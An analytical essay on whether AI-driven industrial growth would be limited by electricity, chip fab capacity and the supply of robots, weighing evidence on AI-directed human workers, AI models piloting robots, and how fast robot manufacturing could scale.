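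Patel thinks data centres can get around this by generating their own power with ship engines, converted aircraft engines, fuel cells, or solar panels and batteries. He knows of 16 manufacturers of gas-powered generating equipment alone, with orders from data centres for hundreds of gigawatts. Many of these options cost more than a large turbine, but power is a small part of the cost of running an AI chip. He estimates that doubling the price of electricity would raise the cost of using one of Nvidia's older chips from $1.40 to $1.50 an hour.

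The American grid also has about 200 gigawatts of capacity that it needs for only a few hours on the hottest days. If batteries covered those hours, data centres could use that capacity. But regulators would have to allow it, and new projects already wait a long time for permits and grid connections. Patel expects about half of the new capacity to bypass the grid by the end of the decade for this reason. He may be too optimistic about the speed, since he also says the United States had great difficulty raising the growth of its power supply from zero to 2% a year.

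### Testing the Samsung engineer's estimate

The Samsung engineer made the most direct attempt to estimate how much robots would add to chip production, guessing that AGI and capable humanoids would raise growth in advanced chip capacity from 14% a year to about 17% or 18%. AGI here means AI that can do all digital office work at ten times human speed. After three years, the world would have only about 8% to 11% more capacity than it would without AGI and humanoids.

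The engineer doesn't think humanoids have much to offer a fab. The purpose-built machines that already move the wafers are cleaner and more reliable than a humanoid would be. A robot technician that confused two similar seals could cause enormous losses, so a fab would test it for months before trusting it. Even perfect robots would reduce waste only enough to raise output by less than 1%. If the problem is a shortage of technicians, training people takes between eight weeks and two years, which the engineer thinks is faster than manufacturing millions of robots.

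These are good reasons to expect a small effect at first, but little evidence supports the number. The 14% comes from SEMI, which forecast in June 2025 that advanced capacity would grow from 850,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 1.4 million in 2028. The engineer then guessed that AI and robots would make this growth 20% to 30% faster. The guess draws on more than three years of work in fabs, but nobody can check it, and it doesn't separate the effect of the robots from that of the AI.

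The starting figure may also be out of date. Patel estimates that chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines in early 2026. If so, ASML's plans would increase the total by about a quarter in each of the next three years, without help from humanoids. The number of wafers will probably grow more slowly, because newer chips need more rounds of EUV printing and memory makers are buying many of the machines.

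Spending on memory fabs can grow much faster than their capacity. SEMI (2026) expects spending on equipment for these fabs to rise by 29% in 2026 and another 11% in 2027, but it expects capacity to grow only from 4.1 million wafers a month in 2026 to 4.2 million in 2027. Much of the money goes into switching to more advanced kinds of memory, which can make each wafer more valuable without increasing the number of wafers.

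A bigger problem is that the estimate covers only two or three years. If a fab takes two to four years to build, one started on the day AGI arrived would contribute almost nothing in that time, however good the robots were. Most of the growth would have to come from fabs already under construction. The estimate is therefore useful evidence against a sudden jump in chip production, but we can infer very little from it about what robots could do over ten years.

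It also counts wafers rather than AI computing power. Better designs can get more computing out of each wafer, and chipmakers can switch production from phones to AI. Patel thinks they have already switched nearly all the advanced capacity they can, but based on his own numbers, more seems to be left. At three and a half machines per gigawatt, the EUV machines in early 2026 could have supplied 70 to 85 gigawatts a year if they had made only AI chips, compared with the 20 to 30 that companies were adding. Older machines are slower, which would explain some of the gap but probably not all.

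Patel does expect AI to take a large share of the memory supply from phones, computers and other consumer devices. Those devices use more than half of the supply, and he predicts that high memory prices will cut phone sales from about 1.1 billion a year to 500 or 600 million in 2027. AI companies could therefore get much more hardware for a few years even if total production grew slowly. But once AI has taken over most of the existing capacity, further growth depends on new fabs.

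### Which delays robots would remove

The delays in the supply chain respond very differently to extra labour. The times below come from Patel and the Samsung engineer.

| Cause of delay | Typical time | What capable robots would change |
|---|---|---|
| Training technicians | 8 weeks to 2 years | Robots could copy the skill from one another |
| Building a data centre | 8 to 12 months | Faster construction |
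| Building a fab | 2 to 4 years | Faster construction, though concrete takes about a month to reach full strength |
| Assembling and installing an EUV machine | 7 to 9 months | Faster assembly, but testing would still take time |
| Processing a wafer | Up to several months | Almost nothing |
| Raising the yield of a new process | 1 to 2 years | Very little |
| Getting permits and grid connections | Varies | Nothing |

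Suppose a company needs three years to build a fab and then 18 months to get a new process working well. Robots that built the fab twice as fast would cut the total from four and a half years to three. Even if robots built it overnight, the company would still wait 18 months. A company that had already perfected the process at another fab would wait less, so robots would save it a larger share of the total time.

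Specialised suppliers are harder to classify. Robots probably couldn't do much about the shortage of Zeiss mirrors within two or three years, because making them takes rare skills and equipment. Over ten years, robots might learn those skills and build more factories for the mirrors and for the machines that make them. A limit that fab operators treat as fixed is often a shortage of labour and equipment further back in the supply chain. The time it takes to resolve the shortages at each stage matters a great deal for how fast an automated industry could grow.

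Some delays come from people deciding to wait. Memory makers, which lost money in 2023, had stopped building fabs. According to Patel, the need for more memory was clear in 2024, but prices took about a year to reflect it, and the companies took another three to six months to start building. Fabs take two years to build, so more than a third of the delay came before construction began. Robots wouldn't have shortened that wait, although AI that made better forecasts might have.

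### Avoiding the hardest suppliers

Chipmakers could also avoid some of these limits by using simpler technology. Chinese companies already make fairly advanced chips without EUV by printing each layer in several passes with an older type of lithography machine. These machines are easier to get. ASML expects to ship about 130 of its best older-type machines in 2026, twice as many as EUV machines.

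It is unclear how much performance this would sacrifice. Dwarkesh Patel pointed out that Nvidia's A100, which uses the older generation of manufacturing, does about a third as many calculations per second as the much newer B100 at the same precision. Some of that gap comes from better chip design, which designers could also apply to chips made in older fabs. Dylan Patel replied that calculations per second are a poor guide, because large AI models run on many chips at once and lose time whenever data moves between them. Less advanced chips each do less work, so a model needs more of them. He mentioned a comparison in which Nvidia's Blackwell chips ran certain models about 20 times faster than the previous generation, although they do only two or three times as many calculations per second.

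That example helps his case less than it seems to. He says both generations used the same manufacturing process, so the improvement came from design and networking rather than finer printing. Some of that improvement might also be possible in older fabs, though Patel says not all of it would be. He accepts that companies could return to these fabs if they became desperate enough for computing power.

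A more radical option is electron-beam lithography, which draws the pattern directly onto the wafer with a beam of electrons. It is far slower than EUV, so a fab would need a huge number of machines to match EUV's output. People choose EUV because it is cheaper at scale, even though its supply chain is extraordinarily complicated. An AI with plenty of robots but no access to ASML might instead build many simple, slow machines. Patel thinks it very unlikely that anything so simple will replace EUV by 2030, but he was talking about commercial chipmakers, who would have little reason to use a slower and more expensive method while they could still buy from ASML.

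New methods also take a long time to become reliable. ASML had EUV working in the early 2010s, but it took another five to seven years to reach mass production. Simpler machines might be quicker to perfect, but they would produce fewer chips for the same labour and equipment. Electron beams therefore look more useful for keeping an AI running without people than for expanding its computing power quickly.

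## Human workers directed by AI as a substitute for robots

Many delays in the supply chain for chips and power come from a shortage of people who know how to do the work, such as electricians and fab technicians. But most of the world's billions of people could connect a pipe or replace a filter if an expert stood next to them and explained how. If AI could give equally good instructions, a lot of physical work could go ahead without robots. This possibility is the most direct challenge to the claim that there can be no substitute for robots soon at the scale a takeoff requires.

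### How AI would direct the work

Shulman described the idea in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He imagines a time when machine intelligence is plentiful but robots, and robot hands in particular, are scarce. An untrained worker would wear a smartphone in a headset, and the AI would tell them which movement to make next and point out mistakes. Augmented-reality glasses, which display images on top of the wearer's view, could also show where a part goes. People already own billions of smartphones, so nobody would have to wait for new equipment.

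AI would manage both the individual workers and the project as a whole. On a building site, it could order materials, schedule each crew and change the plan when a delivery was late. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI would form extra crews. Shulman points out that even factory workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to do. He suggests that physical movement might be about 10% of work today, so a rich country could expand its manual labour tenfold if AI did the thinking. A tenfold increase seems too high, because people get tired, and their hands are often idle because they are waiting for a machine to finish.

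Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expects companies to use AI-directed human workers on a huge scale. In a September 2025 interview, he told Luisa Rodriguez that a company with superintelligent AI would at first pay millions of people to work in special economic zones, areas with their own business rules. The workers would not need to know anything about construction, because the AI would coach them through every step. Kokotajlo calls such a worker a "moist robot". Some of the workers would convert car factories to make real robots, which Shulman also expects. Kokotajlo compares this to American industry's switch to military production in the Second World War, which took several years.

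In her debate with Lee, Cotra describes a version with far fewer people. Millions of robots do most of the physical work and thousands of people do the rest, much as a worker in an almost fully automated factory today still picks things up and puts them down. She wants to know how few people an AI population could manage with, while Shulman, Kokotajlo, and Davidson and Hadshar are more interested in how much a large number of people could produce before robots take over.

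### The tenfold estimate

Davidson and Hadshar made the most detailed estimate of that amount in their research note for Forethought. They think AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, a figure they get by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Estimate | Evidence | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | Differences in pay and output between workers | Advice can't supply strength or practice |
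| Better-run firms | 3 times | Differences in productivity between firms | Some of the difference comes from equipment |
| More manual workers | 2 times | A guess | The new workers need tools and machines |

The product is actually 12, which they round to about ten because all three numbers are uncertain.

The first number comes partly from the pay of American labourers, which ranges from $13 to $26 an hour. The top of that range is twice the bottom but only a third above the middle, and pay also depends on things like the local cost of living. Studies of workers' output are better evidence. In one study of mostly manual jobs, a worker one standard deviation above the mean produced 1.2 times the average. If output follows a bell curve, a worker three standard deviations above the mean, about one in 700, produces 1.6 times the average. A similar study implies 1.9 times for such a worker.

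A twofold gain would therefore make the average worker slightly better than the best of 700 workers. That is a lot to expect from advice, since the best workers may also be stronger or have had years of practice. But AI might find better methods than any worker uses now, and the bell curve could understate how good the best people are.

Workers in poorer countries might gain more. Shulman notes that the average income worldwide is about $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn over $100,000. He thinks bringing workers everywhere closer to the productivity of rich countries could raise output five or ten times. But workers in rich countries also have better machines, roads and electricity supplies. Shulman calls his estimate a "naive view" because it ignores the time needed to build new tools.

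For the second number, Davidson and Hadshar use three papers on productivity differences between firms. Moving a firm up by two standard deviations, from the average to about the top 2%, would multiply its productivity by 1.7 to 3.7. They chose two standard deviations instead of three because AI can't quickly replace a firm's equipment without advanced robots. This correction is sensible but rough, since better equipment could also explain much of the remaining difference. The best firms may also hire better workers, in which case multiplying the first two gains counts some of the same improvement twice.

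The third number, twice as many workers, is not based on data. Doubling the manual workforce would require one office worker to switch for every current manual worker. The new workers would also need buildings, machines and other capital. In his later interview with 80,000 Hours, Shulman said that doubling the number of workers can double output or more, but only after capital has had time to catch up.

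A standard economic model gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Suppose labour earns two-thirds of all income, a common assumption for a whole economy. If the number of machines stays the same, output is proportional to labour raised to the power of two-thirds. Twice as many workers produce only about 1.6 times as much (2^(2/3)). If each of them also does the work of two people, the effective workforce is four times as large, but output is only about 2.5 times as large (4^(2/3)). If better-run firms then triple output, the total increase is about 7.6-fold. With the lowest figure for firms, 1.7, it is about 4.3-fold.

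In the model, people can partly make up for missing machines, but how far they can do so varies by industry. A factory that runs eight hours a day could use the same machines for three shifts. Builders can add crews until the crews get in each other's way. A chip fab that already runs day and night has almost no room for extra shifts or crews. A tenfold gain therefore looks optimistic for the first few years. A severalfold gain is more plausible, with much of it in construction and assembly and very little in making wafers.

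### Why the gain happens only once

AI-directed workers can build houses, power plants and factories, but unlike robots, they can't build more workers. Once everyone willing to do manual work has a good adviser and a well-organised workplace, better advice adds little. Companies can keep buying machines, but output still depends on how many people are available to do what the machines can't.

A tenfold increase is about 3.3 doublings. If it took five years, output would grow by about 58% a year, far faster than any large economy grows today, and then growth would slow sharply. A stock of robots that doubled every year would grow tenfold in about 3.3 years, but it could keep doubling afterwards.

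A one-time gain could still matter a lot if people use it to build robot factories, because the robot loop would then start sooner and from a larger base. Shulman compares human workers to the AI chips that companies already own. Better software makes those chips more useful without manufacturing new ones, and AI instructions could do the same for billions of hands. He thinks people working this way could build enough robots in less than a year to exceed what human arms and legs can do. That is much faster than the wartime conversion he uses as a precedent, and he assumes superhuman planning would provide the extra speed.

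### What happened when novices had AI help

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest experiment on AI help with skilled physical work, which took place in a biology laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Half were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, while the other half used the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks. They had no written procedure or technical help from staff, and had to work out which materials to ask for.

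The main test was whether people could complete three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus. Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference easily explained by chance. So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a useful effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

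They had expected about 40% of the people with AI to succeed and 19% of those without. Other forecasters were also too optimistic. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 47 biosecurity and virology experts and 30 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions. Hong and colleagues report that these forecasts were 27% with AI and 12% without.

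The results on individual tasks were more encouraging. Of the people with AI, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% of the others, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues monitored 22 steps across four of the tasks, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. A statistical model pooling the tasks estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have slightly reduced the chance of success or greatly increased it. Forethought's twofold gain for individual workers falls inside that range, although a novice's chance of success is a different measure from a labourer's daily output.

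The trial also tested something much weaker than Shulman's proposal. Nobody wore a camera that let AI follow the work and interrupt when something went wrong. Participants using AI had to notice problems themselves, think of questions and decide what to show the model, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show people how to move their hands.

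When people tried to assemble DNA, the models often gave them the wrong sequences and materials, a problem unrelated to manual skill. Better AI could fix that, and the models in the trial are now well over a year old. The trial also shows that a large advantage on tests or computer-based tasks doesn't guarantee one at the laboratory bench. METR (2026) notes that OpenAI's o3, which was available in the trial, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI beat novices with only the internet, and even experts, on biology tasks done on a computer.

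AI may do better when the people following its instructions already know how to handle the equipment. OpenAI had an AI system repeatedly propose changes to a laboratory cloning procedure while human scientists set up and ran the experiments. The best changes made the procedure work 79 times better. The result is weak evidence about laboratory work in general, because it comes from one procedure in one set-up, but it is a real case of AI choosing the next step and people carrying it out.

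### Live guidance through goggles and glasses

The closest test of live direction took place in a cleanroom, a dust-free workspace like those in chip factories. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents APEX, a system that monitors people through mixed-reality goggles, which record video, track the wearer's hands and eyes, and map the room. One AI agent plans the procedure, a second identifies the tools and actions in each video frame, and a third works out which step the person has reached. A fourth checks for mistakes and displays the next instruction.

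Lin and colleagues first recorded experts doing the work and matched the recordings to the written steps. This gives APEX examples of timing and handling that a manual leaves out. Novices then used a machine that etches material with plasma. Those with APEX were as productive as a typical experienced user, while those with only the manual often failed to finish. In another task, spreading a thin film by spinning it, novices with APEX got the thickness right on the first attempt, while those with the manual couldn't complete the procedure properly.

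These results suggest that people can learn a cleanroom procedure far faster with live guidance than from a manual. They don't show that APEX is better than a human trainer or a good video, because the comparison group had neither. Several members of the team also work for UltraReality Technology, which gives them a commercial interest in the results. Lin and colleagues suggest the system could cut the time to learn such skills from months or years to hours. That may be true of a single procedure, but a fab technician has to know many procedures and what to do when a machine behaves strangely.

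Other research on guidance is at an earlier stage. *Guided Reality* (2025) presents a system that automatically turns written instructions into pictures placed over the real objects. In its first study, 16 participants found that it improved their experience of learning. *Teaching LLMs to See and Guide* (2025) describes an assistant that uses a worker's gaze, hand movements and conversation to answer questions, but the evaluation rated the answers and didn't measure whether workers performed better.

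The survey *From Seeing to Acting* (2026) recommends tougher tests for industrial use. They should measure how long a job takes, how much of it workers have to redo and how hard it is for them. They should take place in real working conditions, with noise, gloves, dust, oil and an unreliable internet connection. An assistant has to keep track of the current step when somebody interrupts the job, and distinguish harmless variations from real mistakes.

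Remote guidance doesn't always speed up work, even when a human expert provides it. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a study in which doctors guided ambulance crews through smart glasses. The crews had fewer communication breakdowns than they did over the radio, but the calls took longer than they did by phone.

### Skill and training

The most obvious objection is that much of a worker's skill is manual. A person can know where a weld should go and still make a bad one. The laboratory trial suggests that the importance of manual skill varies a lot between tasks. Hong and colleagues had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet more than half of the group without AI taught themselves to do it. By contrast, making the mirrors for ASML's machines probably requires skill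 that workers couldn't learn in a few weeks from an AI speaking through an earpiece.

One big advantage people have over robots is that they already know how to grip a tool, keep their balance and stop pushing when something is about to break, so the AI doesn't have to control any of those things. The AI can also respond more slowly. A 40-second pause makes GPT-6 Astra far too slow to steer a walking robot, but someone assembling a rack of servers can wait that long for the next instruction. The pause would be much more dangerous if the worker were about to touch a live cable.

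Training time will therefore vary by job. The Samsung engineer put it at between eight weeks and two years for fab technicians. AI direction could let people start useful work earlier, because they would learn each task when they needed it. They would still need safety training, and experienced people would have to check the dangerous or expensive parts. A sensible employer might start new workers on simple jobs and save the experts for the rest.

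Data centres look like a good place to try having AI direct human workers. Building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 400,000 people, and tens of millions of Americans work in offices. Many of them couldn't or wouldn't do construction work, but no more than about 2% would have to. Finding enough experienced electricians to supervise them would be harder.

### Consent, rules and remote sites

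Lee hopes that people wouldn't put up with taking orders from an AI through an earpiece all day. Davidson and Hadshar also accept that raising productivity this way could take away some of people's freedom. The approach requires constant monitoring, and workers who only follow instructions have little control over how they do their jobs. Some people would refuse such work, and others would soon quit. Even in the laboratory trial, which paid people by the hour, 25 of the 153 participants dropped out early or missed too many sessions.

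Higher pay could overcome some of this resistance. Kokotajlo assumes that companies would pay their workers, and data centre builders can easily afford high wages. Office workers who had lost their jobs might also have few alternatives, which would make them easier to recruit even though the work would be no more pleasant. Davidson and Hadshar think wages for physical work could rise, although an influx of new workers might prevent this.

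Regulation could slow this work even if plenty of people volunteered for it. Governments decide who may do electrical work, how employers may monitor their staff and where companies can build. Kokotajlo's special economic zones are one way around these rules. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that places such as China and Dubai already build extremely quickly, and he expects governments to allow more construction when the rewards are higher. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries might have an advantage at this stage, and could even achieve industrial dominance after losing the race to AGI. Strict rules in one country might therefore move the work to another instead of stopping it, if that country had access to good enough AI.

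Lee's other objection is that the jobs are scattered. Somebody has to climb the telephone pole, cut down the trees or crawl under the building to connect a cable, and a worker in one place can't do a job in another. A remote site would still need people, but it wouldn't need a different specialist for every kind of repair, because the same person could follow an AI's instructions for all of them. Many of these sites also have workers already. Distance is therefore a serious problem for AIs trying to get by with a few thousand people, but a much smaller one for a takeoff that can still use the whole human workforce.

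## Whether advanced AI could close the robotics gap quickly

Human workers directed by AI could support some of the growth in a takeoff, but companies can't manufacture more workers, so growth beyond that needs capable robots. To supply them, advanced AI would have to control existing robots well, help design better ones and help factories make millions of them. These tasks could proceed at very different speeds. New control software can spread overnight, but a new kind of robot finger has to survive months of use before anyone can rely on it, and a robot factory takes at least six months to build.

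### The teleoperation argument

The quickest route would be to skip most robotics research and have AI pilot robots as a remote human operator does. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in response to an Inference Magazine essay. The essay describes a scenario in which AI researchers invent better robot algorithms, and Byrnes asks why the AI wouldn't just control the robots itself. People can learn teleoperation in hours, and he expects robotics to be no harder than that after a true intelligence explosion.

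Binder reaches the same conclusion by considering remote jobs. He thinks work such as animation and mechanical engineering takes real-time control, spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move, so an AI with those skills would need only a machine to control. Remote operators have already built underwater structures and performed surgery. Binder also doubts that crude hands would hold robots back, since amputees farm and weld with split-hook prostheses, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch. A company could also attach a tool directly to a robot's arm, so the robot wouldn't need to grip it.

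Both versions are partly true by definition, since an AI that learns new physical skills as fast as people do can learn to steer a robot. But the software loop may not need that kind of AI. A system could be very good at improving training algorithms and still be bad at physical tasks, and a takeoff could begin before it learned them. Byrnes might answer that such a system would soon build another that could learn physical skills, but how soon depends on how far today's AI is from learning them as fast as people do.

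The hardware also limits what even a perfect pilot could do. People remotely operating today's robots can fold laundry but struggle with finer work. Byrnes remembers a video, probably more than ten years old, of a remote-controlled robot tidying a messy house, though a video doesn't show how often the robot fails. He suspects that teleoperated robots are more capable and cheaper than the rest of the robotics industry would suggest, but says he is no expert. Surgery is better evidence that teleoperated hardware can be highly capable, but surgical robots are expensive and built for one kind of work.

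### General AI at the controls

In *Project Fetch* (2025), Anthropic tested whether its AI model Claude could help people use a robot they had never seen before. In a one-day contest in August 2025, two teams of four employees, none of them robotics experts, had to program four-legged robots to fetch a beach ball. Only one team could use Claude, and that team took about half as long on the tasks both teams finished. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors, which was surprisingly hard. It didn't prevent an arithmetic mistake that sent the robot charging at the other team's table until the organiser caught it. Neither team got a robot to bring the ball back by itself.

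In the second phase of *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) gave most of the programming tasks to a newer model, Claude Opus 4.7. It worked alone, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop, entered the first prompt and approved the model's commands. Opus 4.7 took less than ten minutes on the four tasks that both human teams had completed, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 for the team that had not.

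Opus 4.7 still couldn't fetch the ball. Its program got the robot into position behind the ball but then knocked the ball around with poor control. People using the handheld controller had managed to fetch it after some practice, by watching where the ball went and correcting their next push. This is close to the comparison that Byrnes's argument needs, and the human pilots did better. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Opus 4.7 had to write a program in advance while the people could steer as they went. An employee with more robotics experience did write a program that worked.

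*VIA* (Hu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford University study, tested AI as the pilot by adapting a screen interface originally meant for human teleoperators. The AI moves a virtual gripper on the camera image, checks that it is in the right place, and then sends the real gripper there. The AI gets no robot training. With GPT-6 Astra as the pilot, a wheeled robot succeeded in 24 of 25 real trials, on tasks that included pulling the small chain on a lamp, folding a towel and wiping a mark off a table. On six simulated tasks, the success rate rose from 38% with a weaker OpenAI model to 73% with a stronger one and 100% with Astra.

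That is good evidence that general improvements in AI carry over to robots, at least for slow jobs with a simple gripper. Leet, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics*, tried to measure how fast this is happening. Nine general-purpose models steered the same two-armed robot through six tasks, such as stacking bowls and capping a pen. They had 20 attempts at each task, with at most 40 actions per attempt and credit for partial progress. The best models averaged 45% to 48%, and the record score doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026. But four months is a short period for a trend, and the record can double only about once more before it reaches the maximum of 100%.

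The models' skills on the same robot were uneven. The five stronger models stacked the bowls in at least 70% of attempts. When the task was to stand two bottles upright, the models managed one bottle in 6 of 180 attempts and never managed both, partly because the bottles were near the limit of the robot's reach. Leet and colleagues also report that another team's tests of Astra on real arms ended after 33 trials because Astra kept ordering unsafe movements that damaged the hardware.

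More realistic work is harder still. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) reports that three leading models failed every test task in a collection of simulated physical jobs. On an easier set, at least one model completed 44% of the tasks. Success also fell as the robots had more joints and moving parts to control, which is a problem for humanoids because they have many joints.

Astra's mistakes are mostly physical. *AgentRoboCritic* (Du, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) split its attempts on 12 sets of manipulation tasks into single actions and examined what went wrong with each. Only 0.2% of the failed actions involved errors such as choosing the wrong object. Many failures happened because the gripper closed slightly too high or too far to one side. Astra detected and corrected more than half of its failures by the end of an attempt, and half of its successful attempts included at least one failed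 action. But it corrected only a third of the failures in which it had to line up two objects precisely, and giving it more actions didn't help. Astra also did the labelling, though human reviewers accepted over 90% of its labels after checking the disagreements.

### Touch, delay and computing power

A person watching through a camera could make many of these mistakes too. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) reports that about 80% of the leading models' failures in its tests came after the robot had made contact with the object. In one simulated task, a robot left a lid six millimetres off centre when the limit was two, and the camera image looked almost the same as a success. In another, three models pushed a button past the end of its travel, where a person's finger would have felt it stop, with a force equal to the weight of 7 to 14 kilograms.

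Touch data greatly helps a general-purpose AI when a robot can supply it. *GPT-6-Astra Understands Touch and Outperform Vision--Tactile--Language--Action Models* (2026) reports that Astra succeeded 99% of the time on a simulated insertion task with touch readings and 31% without them. Astra had guidance drawn from expert demonstrations but had not been retrained to use touch. If this holds on real robots, the lack of touch data is mainly a problem of building better sensors.

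Delay matters more when the AI controls the robot directly. *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* reports that Astra took an average of 7.8 minutes per attempt on one set of simulated tabletop tasks, about nine times as long as specialised robot models. On RoboDojo, a harder set, it took 28 minutes. A lot of useful work can still be done at this speed, because objects such as bolts stay in place while the model computes its next move. Hu and colleagues suggest assembly jobs where reliability matters more than speed, but they rule out tasks like catching a ball.

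General-purpose models also rely on ordinary control software for the details of a movement. They usually choose where the gripper should go, and the software works out the angle of each joint. *Embo-Harness* (2026) reports that when models had to command the joints directly, they succeeded only 20% of the time without practice. This matters less for the teleoperation argument than it might seem, because a human operator doesn't calculate joint angles either.

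Each robot also needs some AI chip capacity. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies*, 50 RoboDojo attempts used 1.13 billion tokens (the small units of text and images that a model processes), or about 23 million per attempt. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* gives a rule of thumb of one dollar per million tokens, so each attempt would cost around $23. If an attempt lasts 28 minutes, the computing would cost nearly $50 an hour.

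Binder's case for cheap robot labour weakens if robots are slow or computing is expensive. He imagines a $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces a person who costs $30 an hour, so it pays for itself in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. At a tenth of human speed, the robot would need more than a year, even with free computing. If computing cost $50 an hour, it would never pay for itself. These prices may fall, though. Leet and colleagues found that the lowest cost of completing one step of a task fell by a factor of 6.2 between July and October 2026.

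Large numbers of robots could still compete with AI research for chips. If each robot needed one kilowatt of AI chips running continuously, ten million robots would need ten gigawatts, a third to a half of the AI chip capacity that companies were adding each year in early 2026. An AI company might prefer to use those chips for research during a software explosion.

### Turning a slow AI into a fast robot

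AI could avoid much of the delay and cost of controlling a robot directly by training a smaller model to do the job without further help. *SEAR* (2026) distinguishes this approach from two others, in which the AI either steers the robot itself, as in VIA, or writes a program that runs without the AI. In the training approach, the AI acts as a researcher. It collects examples from programs that work, trains a robot model on them, tests the result and decides what to try next.

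*Gym-Anything for Robotics* gives an example of the teaching step. A leading AI model wrote control programs for simulated robots, using exact information about the scene that a real robot wouldn't have. Recordings of those programs were then used to train π0.5, a much smaller robot model that takes only camera images and its own joint positions as input. The small model can reuse the results of the large model's slow reasoning many times without repeating it.

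*ENPIRE* (2026) presents a version of this research loop with real robots. Each robot station has its own computer and an AI agent that writes code. The system checks whether each attempt succeeded and resets the objects afterward, so a person doesn't have to. The agents study the failures, consult the research literature and change the training method. In simulation, an agent can do similar work with only a few processors. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026) describes one that improved the walking of a four-legged robot and had to fix engineering faults along the way.

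So far, these systems mainly save human time. In *You Don't Need To Stay in The Loop*, Hang Yu (2026) built a loop that can train and test robot models without anyone watching. In the one case Yu measured, it was no better than a person at choosing which version of the model to keep. Yu also notes that, unlike in ordinary software work, robot tools fail so routinely that the AI has to keep measuring whether each one still works.

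Inference Magazine argues that ideas for better robot algorithms need expensive real-world tests, so research won't speed up as much as it does for AI that works only on computers. But a company can run many tests at once. A thousand robots practising around the clock would record 24,000 hours a day and match the 100,000 hours behind Xiaomi's recent robot model in less than five days, though much of that practice would be repetitive. The data shortage would therefore shrink as companies built more robots, provided the robots could reset their own workspaces and didn't keep breaking.

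### New sensors and muscles

Better control can't give a robot a sense of touch if its fingertips have no sensors. Inference Magazine argues that robots need new hardware before they can do all human physical work, drawing its examples from a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. Three of the agency's projects aim to improve robots' sense of touch. One group has made a material that conducts more electricity when pressed, and plans to combine it with strain and temperature sensors in an artificial skin. Another group locates pressure from changes in voltage across a surface, and a third uses magnetic fields.

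Other ARIA projects aim to replace electric motors. One material has layers of liquid droplets between electrodes and squeezes together when a current flows. It might suit finger joints. Another group has a rubbery material that contracts like a muscle but needs a very high voltage. Several teams want to reduce the number of gearboxes, for example by controlling rotation with magnets or by using clutches that let several joints share one gearbox.

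AI could help a lot with research on robot skin by proposing materials and working out where to place the sensors. But somebody still has to make the skin and find out whether it survives a month of hard use. The essay concludes that very good AI would reduce the number of prototypes without eliminating them. According to the essay, the main question is whether simulations would be good enough, for example, to choose the best magnets for a robot's shoulder while accounting for weight, durability and ease of manufacture.

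Simulation doesn't have to be very good to save a lot of time. Suppose a new skin would normally need 20 rounds of prototypes, each with two weeks of manufacturing and four weeks of wear testing. Running these rounds one after another would take about two years and four months. If AI picked better designs and used simulation to discard the bad ones, five rounds might be enough, which would take about seven months. Testing many designs in parallel could shorten this further, but the final design would still need four weeks of wear testing.

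It is also unclear how much new hardware a takeoff needs. The essay is about robots that can do every human task, but robots that build data centres don't need to be able to do a nurse's job. Binder's examples suggest that clumsy hands with good control can do a great deal of industrial work. New touch sensors look more urgent than artificial muscles, given how many of Astra's mistakes happen after contact.

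### Making millions of robots

Even if AI could control today's robots well tomorrow, there would be very few humanoids to control. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Output had been doubling every six months, but from almost nothing, and most buyers wanted the robots for research or marketing. Manufacturers also made about 570,000 robot arms, a much more mature product whose output was doubling only every eight years.

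Denain and Rivière use past production surges to estimate how fast robot output could grow if robots became able to do most manual work and demand surged at the end of 2027. American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War effort and 2.8 a year during it. Production of small remotely piloted drones sped up much less after the war in Ukraine began, from a factor of 1.11 a year to 1.32. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. A similar jump would make the output of robot arms, wheeled robots and drones double every 10 to 16 months, and could bring humanoid production to between 10 and 30 million a year by the end of 2030.

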